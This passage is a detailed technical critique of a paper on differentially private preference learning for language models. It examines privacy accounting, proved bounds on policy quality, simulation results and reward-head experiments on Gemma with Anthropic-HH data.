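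A cautious developer can calculate an upper limit on ε by assuming that shuffling adds no privacy. If removing a record leaves its place in the batch empty, each pass counts as one noisy step in which the observer knows that the record was in the batch. With a noise multiplier of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, two passes give ε ≈ 6.6, compared with about 0.8 under Poisson accounting. The true ε under secret shuffling may be much lower than 6.6, but the developer would need a separate proof to claim 0.8. The simple fix is to use Poisson sampling, as Cho and Sun did.

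Their experiment has a different mismatch, between two definitions of neighbouring datasets. They define neighbours by replacing one record, but they calculated their noise with Opacus, a library that defines them by adding or removing one. Zhao and colleagues found that Opacus's values match their own add-or-remove calculation to four decimal places when both use Rényi accounting, an older method of adding up privacy loss.

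An add-or-remove guarantee of (ε, δ) becomes (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) under replacement. The table shows the result for Cho and Sun's three budgets, all with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε set in Opacus | ε for replacing a record | δ for replacing a record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 2 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 4 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

For 32,000 training records, 1/n is 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, so the converted δ at the two larger budgets exceeds the level that Dwork and Roth call very dangerous.

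These are general upper limits, and a direct calculation for replacement may give smaller values. Rényi accounting also overstates the privacy loss. In one of Zhao and colleagues' settings, it gave ε = 1.46 where a tighter method gave 1.00. Cho and Sun's true ε for replacement may therefore be less than double the stated one. The mismatch shouldn't change the ranking of their methods, because they used the same library and convention for all of them. A developer who wants (1, 10⁻⁵) for replacement can set the targets in Opacus to ε = 0.5 and δ = 3.8 × 10⁻⁶.

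Even when the privacy accounting is correct, an implementation can break the proof's assumptions. Zhao and colleagues' proof assumes that one problem can't affect another's reward, but their verifier stops after ten seconds, so a correct answer could fail because other problems had slowed the machine down. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round the noise and the gradients. Zhao and colleagues disclose both gaps but do not measure their effect on privacy.

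They tested whether their code clips and samples correctly. In one test, they added an artificial gradient of size one trillion to a small dataset and checked that the clipped sum moved by no more than the clipping bound C, apart from rounding. In another, they changed one problem's rewards and confirmed that another problem's gradient stayed exactly the same. A developer can run the same checks on a reward model before training it on private records.

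## Proved limits on how good the policy can be

The post-processing theorem holds for any policy, however bad, so the policy's quality needs a separate proof. Cho and Sun measure quality by the suboptimality gap, which is how far a policy's KL-regularised value, computed with the true reward r*, falls short of the best possible value. If π* is the reference policy reweighted with r*, the earlier algebra for the closed form gives

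gap(π) = (1/η) · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x) ) ].

In the example with answers A, B and C at η = 1, suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2 but the private reward model scores C at 1.5. The gap is then 0.031. The best policy improves on the reference policy's value by 0.327, so the error removes about 9% of that improvement.

Cho and Sun prove an upper bound on the gap for their method and a lower bound for every private method. They conclude that their method is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, in two of three regimes. But the upper bound hides a strong dependence on the number of features, which undermines this conclusion.

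### Four assumptions

The first assumption is that records are independent, both answers in each record come from the reference policy, and people choose between them according to the Bradley–Terry model. An engineer who contributes ten related records breaks the independence. The language-model experiment also violates the assumption, because Anthropic's models wrote the answers in the dataset while the reference policy was Gemma.

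Second, the true reward is exactly linear in d known features: r*(x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), θ*⟩. The theorem therefore doesn't cover errors that arise when the features miss something people care about. The feature vectors have length at most L and the weights θ* have length at most R, so every reward lies between −RL and RL.

The third assumption, non-degeneracy, requires that the two answers in a record differ at least some of the time along every direction of the feature space. If u is the difference between their feature vectors, the smallest eigenvalue λ of the matrix E[uuᵀ] must be positive. If the differences in two features were always proportional, λ would be zero and no number of comparisons could separate the two features' weights.

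The fourth is coverage, which means that no policy under consideration makes any answer more than W times as likely as the reference policy does. For reweighted policies, the earlier limit for bounded rewards implies that W is at most e^(2ηRL), which is about 160,000 when η = 2 and RL = 3.

### The upper bound and its proof

Under these assumptions, and with enough records, the gap of the reweighted policy is with high probability at most of order

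ηd/n + ηd/(n²ε²).

The first term comes from learning from a finite number of records and is present even without privacy, while the second comes from the privacy protection. Doubling the number of records halves the first term and divides the second by four, so privacy matters less as the dataset grows.

The proof starts from the reward error g(x, a) = r̃(x, a) − r*(x, a), where r̃ is the private reward. Blend the two rewards as r* + t·g, with t running from 0 to 1, and let πₜ be the policy that the blend produces. At t = 0 this is the best policy, and at t = 1 it is the private one. Differentiating the value along this path gives

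gap = η · ∫₀¹ t · E[ Var( g(x, a) ) ] dt,

where the variance is over answers drawn from πₜ. It is a variance because an error that is the same for every answer to a prompt doesn't change the policy. In the three-answer example, g is −0.5 for C and zero for the others, which gives a variance of about 0.06 along the whole path. Half of that is the gap of 0.031.

A variance is at most the mean of the square, so the gap is at most η times the mean squared reward error under some blended policy. Coverage lets Cho and Sun replace that policy with the reference policy at the price of a factor W. Since rewards are linear, the error at any answer is at most L times the distance between the private weights θ̃ and the true weights θ*. Together,

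gap ≤ η · W · L² · ‖θ̃ − θ*‖².

The last step splits this distance at θ̂, the weights that ordinary training without noise would find:

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ 2‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + 2‖θ̃ − θ̂‖².

The first part is ordinary statistical error, of order d/n, and the second is the effect of the privacy noise. Non-degeneracy makes the training loss strongly convex, so it rises at least as fast as a parabola around its minimum. The weights θ̃ therefore can't be far from θ̂ unless their loss is noticeably higher. A known result for private gradient descent limits this excess loss to order d/(n²ε²), which limits the squared distance to the same order. Without strong convexity, the error added by privacy typically falls only as 1/n.

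The theorem also depends on the clean gradient bound of 2L, which determines how much noise the training needs. It covers a version of private gradient descent that samples one record per step and keeps the weights within radius R, but the language-model experiment used AdamW with batches of 64.

### Factors that the rate leaves out

The word "order" hides several large factors. With the ones from the proof put back, the bound has the form

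η · W · L² · [ d / (λc²n) + L² · d · log²(n/δ) · log(1/δ) / (λ²c²n²ε²) ],

apart from fixed numerical constants and the dependence on the allowed failure probability. Here c is the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve over the possible reward gaps.

The logarithmic factor log²(n/δ) · log(1/δ) is large, about 3,900 for n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Under the simple rate, the privacy term drops below the statistical term once n exceeds 1/ε², which is 1 record at ε = 1 and 100 records at ε = 0.1. Including the logarithms, but still omitting everything else, raises these thresholds to about 4,600 and 720,000 records. Much of this factor probably comes from loose accounting in the older result behind the proof. For comparison, Gaussian noise calibrated exactly to a single release at (ε, δ) = (1, 10⁻⁵) has a variance of only 14 times the squared sensitivity.

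The slope c shrinks quickly as rewards grow, and both terms contain 1/c².

| Largest reward RL | Slope c | 1/c² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 91 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 164,000 |
| 5 | 0.000045 | 485 million |

When one answer wins 99.8% of the time, another comparison reveals little about how much better it is. But the proof treats every pair as if it were as lopsided as the most extreme one, so the table's values are far more pessimistic than typical data would justify. Because 1/c² multiplies both terms, it changes the size of the bound but not the ratio between the terms.

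The bound can also depend on η through the coverage term W. It is linear in η only if W stays fixed, and the general limit on W grows exponentially with η.

The smallest eigenvalue λ matters most, because it depends on the number of features. The d eigenvalues of E[uuᵀ] add up to the average squared length of u, which is at most 4L². The smallest is therefore at most 4L²/d, so L²/λ is at least d/4. In the full bound, this makes the d/n term at least d²/(4n) and the d/(n²ε²) term at least d³/(16n²ε²), before the other factors are included. Allowing longer feature vectors doesn't help, because rescaling the features leaves L²/λ unchanged.

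Some of this extra dependence comes from the proof and some is real. The proof loses a factor of L²/λ in each term when it replaces the variance by L²‖θ̃ − θ*‖². The variance is on average half the mean squared error in reward gaps under the reference policy, and keeping it restores the statistical term to ηd/n. The privacy term then becomes ηd · (L²/λ)/(n²ε²), apart from the factors already discussed, which is still at least of order ηd²/(n²ε²). Cho and Sun's claim that privacy does not worsen the dependence on dimension would be true only if λ stayed fixed relative to L² as d grew, which is impossible.

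The theorem also requires n ≥ (32L²/λ) · log(d/ρ), where ρ is the allowed probability of failure. This is at least 8d · log(d/ρ), even when the features are perfectly balanced. For the 2,048 features in the Gemma experiment and ρ = 5%, this minimum is about 174,000 records. The experiment trained on 32,000, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

### The lower bound

A lower bound has to cover every private algorithm, including ones nobody has invented. Cho and Sun consider the best possible algorithm, judged by its average gap on whichever true reward suits it worst. Their Theorem 10 states that, for ε ≤ 1, δ ≤ ε and n above a multiple of d, this gap is at least of order

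max{ d/n, min{ 1/(nε), d/(n²ε²) } },

with η treated as a constant. The d/n part comes from earlier work on the problem without privacy.

For the privacy part they construct two possible worlds. There are d equally likely prompts with two answers each. People are indifferent between the answers to every prompt except one, x₀. In the first world, the reward of answer 1 to x₀ is higher than that of answer 0 by s, and in the second it is lower by s. An algorithm must work out from the records which world it is in. If its policy leans the wrong way on x₀, the gap is at least

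(1/(ηd)) · log cosh(ηs/2),

where the factor 1/d appears because only one prompt in d is x₀.

With d = 10, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, about 100 records concern x₀. If s = 0.2, people choose answer 1 in about 55 of them in the first world and 45 in the second. Without privacy, a majority vote would identify the right world about 84% of the time. But one can pair the datasets of the two worlds so that paired datasets differ in only about 10 labels on average. By group privacy, changing 10 records can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(10 × 0.1) = e, apart from δ. A private algorithm therefore often favors the wrong answer.

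In general, the paired datasets differ in about (n/d) · s/2 records when s is small, so the two worlds remain hard to tell apart as long as s is at most of order d/(nε). Setting s to this value gives the privacy part of the bound. When n is well above d/ε, this part is of order d/(n²ε²), because log cosh(v) is close to v²/2 for small v. When n is well below d/ε, it is of order 1/(nε), because log cosh(v) grows only linearly for large v.

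### Three regimes, one of them usually empty

Cho and Sun compare the two bounds by sample size, ignoring constants, logarithms and η.

| Number of records | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1/ε² | d/n | d/n |
| Between d/ε and 1/ε² | d/(n²ε²) | d/(n²ε²) |
| Below both d/ε and 1/ε² | d/(n²ε²) | 1/(nε) |

The effect of privacy is negligible in the first regime and dominant in the second. The paper claims optimality for both, but not for the third.

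The second regime exists only if d/ε is smaller than 1/ε², which means d must be below 1/ε. With 7 features and ε = 0.01, it runs from 700 to 10,000 records. With 7 features and ε = 1, it is empty because its lower limit would be 7 records and its upper limit 1. With 2,048 features, it exists only if ε is below 0.0005. The simulations used 3 to 9 features and the language-model experiment used 2,048, with ε never below 0.5, so none could have entered the regime.

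The privacy part of the lower bound in Theorem 10 is at most 1/(nε), which is smaller than d/n whenever d exceeds 1/ε. For any realistic reward model, the bound therefore reduces to the limit that holds without privacy, and it can't be used to determine how much worse privacy makes the policy.

### The hard example breaks an assumption of the upper bound

In the two-world construction, only answer 1 to x₀ has a non-zero feature vector. The difference u between two answers' feature vectors is therefore either zero or parallel to one fixed direction, so E[uuᵀ] has rank one. With two or more features, its smallest eigenvalue is zero. This violates the upper bound's non-degeneracy assumption, so the upper bound doesn't apply to the example used to prove the lower bound. Because the two theorems concern different classes of problem, their agreement doesn't establish that the method is optimal.

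Giving answer 1 to each prompt its own feature, while keeping people indifferent on every prompt except x₀, repairs this. The two-worlds argument still works. If the reference policy chooses each answer with equal probability, every eigenvalue of E[uuᵀ] is now 1/(2d), so the assumption holds. But λ now shrinks as d grows, and the full upper bound has a privacy term of order d³/(n²ε²), while the lower bound is d/(n²ε²).

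The repaired example also makes it possible to find the true loss due to privacy. Suppose people's preferences are unknown on every prompt instead of only on x₀. About n/(2d) records compare the two answers to any given prompt, because the reference policy drew the same answer twice in the other half of that prompt's records. A private algorithm has to hide changes of about 1/ε labels, so the share of wins stays uncertain by about 2d/(nε), and the reward gap is uncertain by a multiple of that. The loss on each prompt is proportional to η times the square of this uncertainty, or ηd²/(n²ε²), and it now occurs on every prompt instead of one in d.

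The private version of Assouad's lemma, a standard technique for lower bounds, makes this argument rigorous if R is large enough to allow such reward gaps on all prompts at once. In this example, an algorithm can also achieve that order by adding noise of size 1/ε to each prompt's count of wins. The loss due to privacy is therefore d times as large as in Cho and Sun's lower bound.

Other results agree. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for δ = 0, any algorithm that protects the labels has a mean squared error in reward gaps of at least order d/n + d²/(n²ε²). This limit also applies to algorithms that protect whole records, because they protect the labels too. Chowdhury and colleagues also cite an earlier lower bound that contains d², for a related problem with private features and δ above zero.

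With d² in the privacy term, that term dominates until n reaches about d/ε² rather than 1/ε². The regime between d/ε and d/ε² then exists for every ε below 1. For 2,048 features, it runs from about 4,100 to 8,200 records at ε = 0.5, and from 20,000 to 205,000 at ε = 0.1, before constants and logarithms. At ε = 0.1, a developer with 50,000 records who relied on the published threshold of 1/ε² would conclude that privacy adds little error, although it would probably be the main source of error.

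The upper bound still has the same basic form, in which privacy adds a separate term that falls as the inverse square of the number of records. With the sharper version of the proof, private training matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic and reward-scale factors when the features are evenly spread. Real language-model features are far from evenly spread, and for them L²/λ can be much larger than d.

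### Best-of-N falls outside the theorem

The upper bound covers the exactly reweighted policy. For language models, Cho and Sun instead use best-of-N, which leaves a gap even with a perfect reward model. In the three-answer example with the true rewards, the gap is 0.058 for N = 2, 0.025 for N = 3 and 0.059 for N = 4, and more preference records would not reduce it. At N = 2 or 4, this gap is larger than the one caused by a half-point error in C's score.

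A weaker guarantee follows from the fact that best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as the reference policy does. If the private reward model has mean squared error m under the reference policy, the answer selected with it has an expected true reward at most 2√(Nm) below that of the answer with the highest true reward among the N. For m = 0.01, this bound is 0.4 when N = 4 and 1.1 when N = 32.

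Because of the square root, this limit falls only as 1/√n when statistical error dominates, while the reweighted policy's gap falls as 1/n. The limit also grows with N, since a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates. These are worst-case limits, and best-of-N may do much better in practice.

### Rates under label privacy

Several papers prove rates for the case where only the label is private. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, study the same KL-regularised gap as Cho and Sun, but in the local model, where people randomise their own labels. (They are a different team from the Wu and colleagues who trained PPO privately.)

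The algorithm fits a reward model to the randomised labels and then applies pessimism, which means lowering each estimated reward by more where the data are thin. As a result, the reference policy has to cover only the best policy well, not every policy in the class.

For a linear reward, their upper and lower bounds are both of order ηd/((e^ε − 1)²n) for ε up to 1, ignoring coverage, reward-scale and logarithmic factors. The bounds depend less strongly on reward scale than those in Cho and Sun's proof. For rewards that span a range of 4, the factor is e⁴ ≈ 55, compared with 3,200 in Cho and Sun's proof.

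The 1/n rate depends on the KL term. The regularised value is flat near the best policy, so a small reward error reduces the value only in proportion to the error's square. Without the KL term, a small error can switch the policy entirely from one answer to another, and the best earlier rate that Wu and colleagues cite for that case is 1/√n.

Local randomisation has the effect of shrinking the dataset. At ε = 1 the corrected loss keeps 46% of the training signal, and the effective number of records is the square of that share, or 21%, of the actual number. For 32,000 records, the effective number is about 1,900 at ε = 0.5, 6,800 at ε = 1 and 18,600 at ε = 2.

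Chowdhury and colleagues obtain the same kind of rate in the local model, but for the error in the reward weights instead of the policy's gap. In the central model, where the developer holds the true labels, the extra error from privacy falls much faster.

| Result | Protected unit | Trust model | Quantity | Privacy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun, upper bound as stated | Whole record | Central | Policy gap | ηd/(n²ε²) |
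| Wu and colleagues, both bounds | Label | Local | Policy gap | ηd/((e^ε − 1)²n) |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, both bounds | Label | Local | Squared error in reward gaps | d/((e^ε − 1)²n) |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, lower bound for δ = 0 | Label | Central | Squared error in reward gaps | d²/(n²ε²) |

In the first two rows, the privacy term is smaller for protecting the whole record than for protecting the label, by a factor of about 11,000 at ε = 1 and n = 32,000. Most of that difference comes from the trust model. A local algorithm randomises every label, and the errors average out slowly. A central algorithm adds noise only to quantities computed from the whole dataset, where each record has little influence. Under the same trust model and the same definition of neighbours, label privacy can't be harder than whole-record privacy.

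Cho and Sun also need a positive λ and coverage of every policy, while Wu and colleagues need neither. Weight error and loss in policy quality are also different measures, because an error in the weights affects quality only in directions where answers differ.

Chowdhury and colleagues compare the two units more fairly. Their central method adds one random term to the training loss and then finds the exact minimum. Protecting whole records instead of labels requires noise with about four times the standard deviation at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, plus a condition on the regularisation. The noise still scales the same way with ε and δ. By this analysis, a developer who already holds the data can protect the engineer's prompt as well as the label by increasing the noise by a constant factor.

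In the local model, by contrast, the engineer would have to randomise the question about Parkinson's drugs before sending it. Chowdhury and colleagues leave reward estimation under that kind of protection as an open problem.

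## Simulations with a known true reward

The proofs don't show how large the suboptimality gap is in practice, because the bounds omit large factors. Nobody can measure the gap on real preference data either, since the true reward is unknown. In a simulation, researchers choose the true reward themselves, generate artificial preferences from it and calculate each policy's gap. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, call this knowledge of the truth a key strength of simulations. They also recommend asking whether the artificial data favour one of the methods.

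### Four answers and a linear reward

In Cho and Sun's simulations, a prompt is a short list of random numbers x₁, x₂, … between −1 and 1. An answer is a pair of signs, u and v, each +1 or −1, so there are at most four different answers. The d features alternate between u·xⱼ and v·(xⱼ² − 1/3), where d is 3, 5, 7 or 9. The true weights alternate between +1/√d and −1/√d.

For example, when d = 3 and the prompt is (0.9, 0.3), the answer with u = +1 and v = −1 has a true reward of 0.97, and the answer with u = +1 and v = +1 has a true reward of 0.42. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the simulated person prefers the first answer 63% of the time.

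Cho and Sun ran 30 independent trials of each setting with δ = 10⁻⁵ and calculated each policy's value on 2,000 prompts. They set the clipping norm to C = 2L, where L is the largest possible length of a feature vector. The comparisons below use seven features. There are few enough answers that the reward-only design can reweight the reference policy exactly, so the simulations don't test best-of-N.

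These conditions favour a linear reward head because the true reward is exactly linear in the features the model receives. The simulations also use only seven features, compared with 2,048 in the Gemma experiment.

### The two rivals

The first baseline, private DPO, applies DP-SGD to the DPO loss on all the records. The second trains a private reward model on one half of the records and privately updates the policy on the other half, with each step using the full (ε, δ) budget.

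That policy update is a simplified, offline form of PPO. The private PPO of Wu and colleagues keeps sampling new answers as the policy changes. Cho and Sun's version uses only the recorded pairs, and takes the difference between the two answers' private scores as a fixed advantage. It compares the policy's odds of choosing the winner over the loser with the reference policy's odds. If the reward model also scores the winner higher, the objective stops increasing once the policy's odds are 20% above the reference policy's. Ordinary PPO has a similar limit but measures it from the latest version of the policy, so the policy can move further with every update. Cho and Sun's version always measures it from the reference policy, although the best policy may need to double or triple the odds for some pairs.

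A bigger problem is the penalty meant to keep the policy near the reference, which Cho and Sun's appendix defines as the average of log(π/π₀) over the recorded answers, adjusted for length. For single-choice answers drawn from π₀, this average equals −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is zero when the policies are equal and negative otherwise, so minimising it pushes the policy away from the reference. If the simulations used this formula, the penalty amplified any drift caused by the noise. The split pipeline's results are therefore weak evidence against private PPO in general.

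### Gaps at 1,000 records

The table shows the mean gaps at ε = 1 with 1,000 records. The second column shows the largest improvement over the reference that any policy could achieve. That column and the split pipeline's last two gaps follow from the mean changes in value that Cho and Sun report.

| η | Best possible improvement | Reward-only design | Split pipeline | Private DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
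| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.024 | 0.059 | 0.270 |
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.073 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.186 | 0.070 | 0.120 | 0.093 |

A policy whose gap is larger than the best possible improvement is worse than the reference on average. At η = 0.5, the reward-only design achieved 57% of the best possible improvement. The split pipeline ended slightly below the reference, and private DPO fell below the reference by almost four times the best possible improvement.

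The results for smaller datasets separate the effect of splitting the records from the weaknesses of the simplified PPO. With 500 records, the reward-only design had a gap of 0.072 at η = 1, almost the same as the split pipeline's 0.073 with 1,000. Losing half the data for reward training is therefore enough to explain the split pipeline's whole disadvantage at η = 1, and roughly half of it at η = 0.5 and η = 2. This is good evidence for training the reward model on all the records, and it doesn't depend on how well Cho and Sun implemented PPO.

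At η = 1, relaxing the budget from ε = 1 to ε = 2 lowered the reward-only gap from 0.043 to 0.020. Privacy noise therefore caused more than half of the gap at ε = 1. Yet 1,000 records far exceed Cho and Sun's threshold of 1/ε², above which privacy should have a negligible effect.

According to their abstract, the simulations confirm the predicted scaling. The gap shrinks with more records and a larger ε, and it grows with the number of features. But both terms of the proved bound at least halve when the number of records doubles, while the measured gap shrank by a factor of only 1.8 at η = 0.5, 1.7 at η = 1 and 1.3 at η = 2 between 500 and 1,000 records. This doesn't refute the theory, because the bound is only an upper bound, but the simulations support the direction of its predictions and not the rate.

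### Why the ranking changes with η

In a log-linear policy, an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) shows that DPO with such a policy becomes logistic regression on the same feature differences as reward learning. If the reference policy is uniform, the ideal policy weights are η times the true reward weights, so the two are equal at η = 1, which explains the tie.

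At η = 1, the two methods therefore minimise the same loss, and they add the same amount of noise if they use the same clipping norm. Cho and Sun's results are consistent with this at every sample size. With 100, 500 and 1,000 records, the gaps were 0.203, 0.072 and 0.043 for the reward-only design and 0.225, 0.070 and 0.043 for private DPO.

Changing η affects the methods' errors differently. The reward-only design trains the same reward model for every η, then multiplies its scores, including their errors, by η. With 100 records, its gap rises from 0.126 at η = 0.5 to 0.323 at η = 2. DPO learns the policy's weights directly, so no later step multiplies its errors, and its gap at η = 2 is 0.176. With 1,000 records, the reward model is accurate enough that the reward-only design has the smaller gap, at 0.070 against 0.093 for DPO.

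At η = 0.5 the multiplication helps because it halves the errors. If noise moved the weights of both methods by the same amount, DPO's gap would be 1/η² times that of the reward-only design, or four times as large at η = 0.5 and a quarter as large at η = 2. With 100 records, the measured ratio is 3.4 at η = 0.5 and 0.5 at η = 2. With 1,000 records and η = 0.5, the ratio is 11, so unequal amplification can't be the whole explanation.

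For a log-linear policy, a developer could remove the difference by changing DPO's clipping norm and learning rate. DPO's gradient is 1/η times the reward gradient, and raising its clipping norm to C/η scales the noise by the same factor. With a learning rate η² times that of the reward model, each DPO step is exactly η times the corresponding reward step, and the two methods produce the same policy. At η = 0.5, the clipping norm is 4L and the learning rate is a quarter of the reward model's.

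If Cho and Sun's DPO policy was log-linear in the same features, as the tie suggests, its poor result at η = 0.5 comes from its training settings, not from a weakness in the DPO objective. The equivalence does not hold for a language model, where DPO trains weights inside a deep network.

### Policies worse than the reference

Private training can make a good reference policy worse. The table gives the share of the 30 runs in which the final policy had a lower KL-regularised value than the reference, with the mean change in value in brackets. All runs used ε = 1.

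| η | Records | Reward-only design | Split pipeline | Private DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 86.7% (−0.070) | 100% (−0.268) | 100% (−0.374) |
| 0.5 | 500 | 20.0% (+0.012) | 86.7% (−0.050) | 100% (−0.196) |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 6.7% (+0.032) | 46.7% (−0.003) | 100% (−0.214) |
| 1 | 100 | 96.7% (−0.096) | 96.7% (−0.166) | 90.0% (−0.118) |
| 1 | 500 | 13.3% (+0.035) | 46.7% (−0.005) | 16.7% (+0.037) |
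| 1 | 1,000 | 0% (+0.064) | 13.3% (+0.034) | 3.3% (+0.064) |
| 2 | 100 | 80.0% (−0.135) | 76.7% (−0.100) | 30.0% (+0.013) |
| 2 | 500 | 0% (+0.096) | 30.0% (+0.029) | 0% (+0.095) |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0% (+0.116) | 10.0% (+0.066) | 0% (+0.093) |

The reward-only design can also fail, and with 100 records it nearly always does. When η is small, the best policy improves on the reference by about η/2 times the variance of the true reward across answers. Errors in the private reward reduce this improvement by about η/2 times their own variance, so the policy derived from the private reward beats the reference only if the errors vary less than the true reward does.

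In the simulation with seven features, the true reward has a variance of about 0.23. The measured gaps at η = 0.5 imply an error variance of about 0.50 with 100 records and 0.10 with 1,000, so the private reward model is mostly noise with 100 records. Since η multiplies both sides of the comparison, keeping the policy closer to the reference reduces the damage from a bad reward model but doesn't make the policy better than the reference.

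Thirty runs give only rough percentages. The reward-only design's 6.7% failure rate is 2 runs out of 30, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 22%. Chance still can't explain the contrast with private DPO, which failed in all 90 runs at η = 0.5. But the difference between 0% and 3.3% at η = 1 comes from a single run.

### The clipping-norm test

Cho and Sun tested whether private DPO failed at η = 0.5 because clipping distorted its gradients. They trained both rival methods with the clipping norm C set to L, 2L and 4L, which for seven features are about 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2. Both methods got worse as C grew, so simply raising C would not have fixed them.

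The result is unsurprising, because few gradients were long enough for clipping to matter. If the recorded pairs are independent draws from four equally likely answers, a typical DPO gradient at the start of training is about 1.8 long at η = 0.5. Raising C far above that length adds noise and preserves almost no extra signal.

The smallest of the three values tested for the clipping norm C was the best, so the optimum may be lower still. *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* (2022) reports that private image classifiers are typically most accurate when C is below some threshold, and recommends tuning C and the learning rate together. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) searched clipping norms from 0.05 to 1 on one task and from 0.1 to 3 on another.

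The learning rate matters because the noise in each step is proportional to the learning rate times C. According to *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022), DP-SGD can therefore appear sensitive to the clipping norm when the learning rate is not carefully tuned. Cho and Sun do not report adjusting the learning rate when they changed C. For a log-linear policy, the setting with the worst results, C = 4L, would have produced the same policy as the reward-only design if its learning rate had been a quarter of the reward model's.

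The competing methods' settings deserve this much scrutiny because Cho and Sun designed the artificial data, implemented those methods and proposed the method that performed best. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, warn that researchers may know competing methods less well than their own and implement them suboptimally. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, invented a prediction method with no expected advantage and made it appear superior to established ones by deliberately using questionable research practices.

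Nothing suggests that Cho and Sun did this, and they report the case in which private DPO performs better. But the size of their method's lead at η = 0.5 depends on settings that no independent team has tuned. Better settings might also improve the reward-only design, because its noise is large enough to hide a gradient of length 4.6, while its typical gradient at the start of training has a length of about 0.9.

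## Experiments with language models

The true reward is unknown for real preference data, so researchers measure how often a model's scores agree with people's recorded choices, or ask a judge, usually another language model, to compare the answers the model writes. Cho and Sun measured agreement with recorded choices.

The experiments used 40,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, with 32,000 for training and 8,000 for testing. Each private stage made two passes over its data, with dialogues limited to 256 tokens. The experiment settings list the pairs as the first 40,000 entries of the training file. The public file begins with about 42,500 comparisons about harmlessness, so the sample probably contains few about helpfulness, the quality that matters most for the engineer's question about Parkinson's drugs.

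The table gives the share of test pairs in which each method scored the preferred answer higher, averaged over three seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Score used | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward head | Reward | 58.9% (0.5) | 59.4% (0.7) | 59.7% (0.6) |
| Split pipeline | Log-likelihood | 53.0% (1.2) | 52.9% (1.6) | 52.8% (1.7) |
| Private DPO | Log-likelihood | 51.9% (1.1) | 51.9% (1.1) | 52.0% (1.2) |

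With 8,000 test pairs, chance moves a score by about 0.6 percentage points, too little to explain a lead of six to eight points. The different scoring methods might explain part of the lead.

### Rewards against log-likelihoods

Cho and Sun scored each policy by the total log-probability it gives to an answer. Every extra token lowers that total, so the measure favours short answers. If each token has an average log-probability of −1, an answer 20 tokens longer than another scores 20 lower.

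Successful preference training changes log-probabilities by much less than that. When Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with ordinary DPO, the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected answers grew by an average of 3.9 relative to the reference policy. A policy could therefore learn a lot about people's preferences and still rank most pairs by length.

DPO's own reward avoids this problem because it subtracts the reference policy's log-probability, which removes most of the effect of length. Jiang and colleagues scored DPO this way. Cho and Sun had already stored the reference log-probabilities for the training pairs, so the same calculation on the test pairs would have been easy to add. Their results table also omits untrained Gemma, which might itself score about 52% on their measure. Private DPO's score hardly changes with ε, as one would expect if training barely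 changed the policy.

Fairer scoring would probably narrow the gap without reversing the order. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, DPO with DP-SGD reached only 55%, even with the reference subtracted and a much looser budget of ε = 16. They tried clipping norms from 0.1 to 100 and saw no clear improvement. However, they used the original DPO paper's learning rate throughout, and private training often needs a different one.

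The head also has far fewer trained weights than the policies, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of the reward objective from the benefit of training fewer weights. The split pipeline offered a more direct comparison because it includes a private reward model trained on half the records. Reporting that model's accuracy would have shown how much the split reduces accuracy.

These scores measure the ranking of old answers written by Anthropic's models, which is a different task from choosing among the new Gemma answers that users would read. Cho and Sun show best-of-N on one prompt, which asks for the phone number of a company's chief executive. With 2 or 4 candidates, the selected answer gave an invented number, but with 8, 16 or 32 it was a refusal, which the annotator also preferred.

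The small pools may have contained no refusals, as Cho and Sun suggest, or the reward model may not have selected them. If half of Gemma's answers to this prompt were refusals, random picks would be refusals at all three larger settings one time in eight. Cho and Sun present the example as an illustration, not a benchmark.

### Is 60% a ceiling?

The reward head gained less than one percentage point when ε rose from 0.5 to 2. Cho and Sun attribute this to a capacity ceiling. They think Gemma's frozen features contain a strong preference signal that a linear head can extract even when ε is small, and that a larger ε can't add information the features lack.

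The curve is fairly flat partly because quadrupling ε reduced the noise by only about 40%. For the batch size, number of steps and type of accounting used, the required noise multipliers are about 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7 from the tightest budget to the loosest. With three seeds, the gain of 0.8 points is also hard to distinguish from chance.

Cho and Sun do not report the head's non-private accuracy, which would be the ceiling for its private accuracy. Their three averages give a rough estimate of 60% for this ceiling, assuming the noise acts like an independent error added to each reward.

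That would be the limit of this training set-up, which may be lower than the limit of Gemma's features. Clipping at C = 1, the 256-token limit and the short training all stay the same when ε changes. Two more runs, one without noise and one without noise or clipping, would separate these causes.

For a loose comparison, Jiang and colleagues measured 62.5% for Pythia-2.8B, 64.8% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 66.2% for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct using non-private DPO on Anthropic-HH. They trained on about five times as many records and used different models, so the difference of three to six points may not be due to privacy.

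### A free policy that is worse than its starting point

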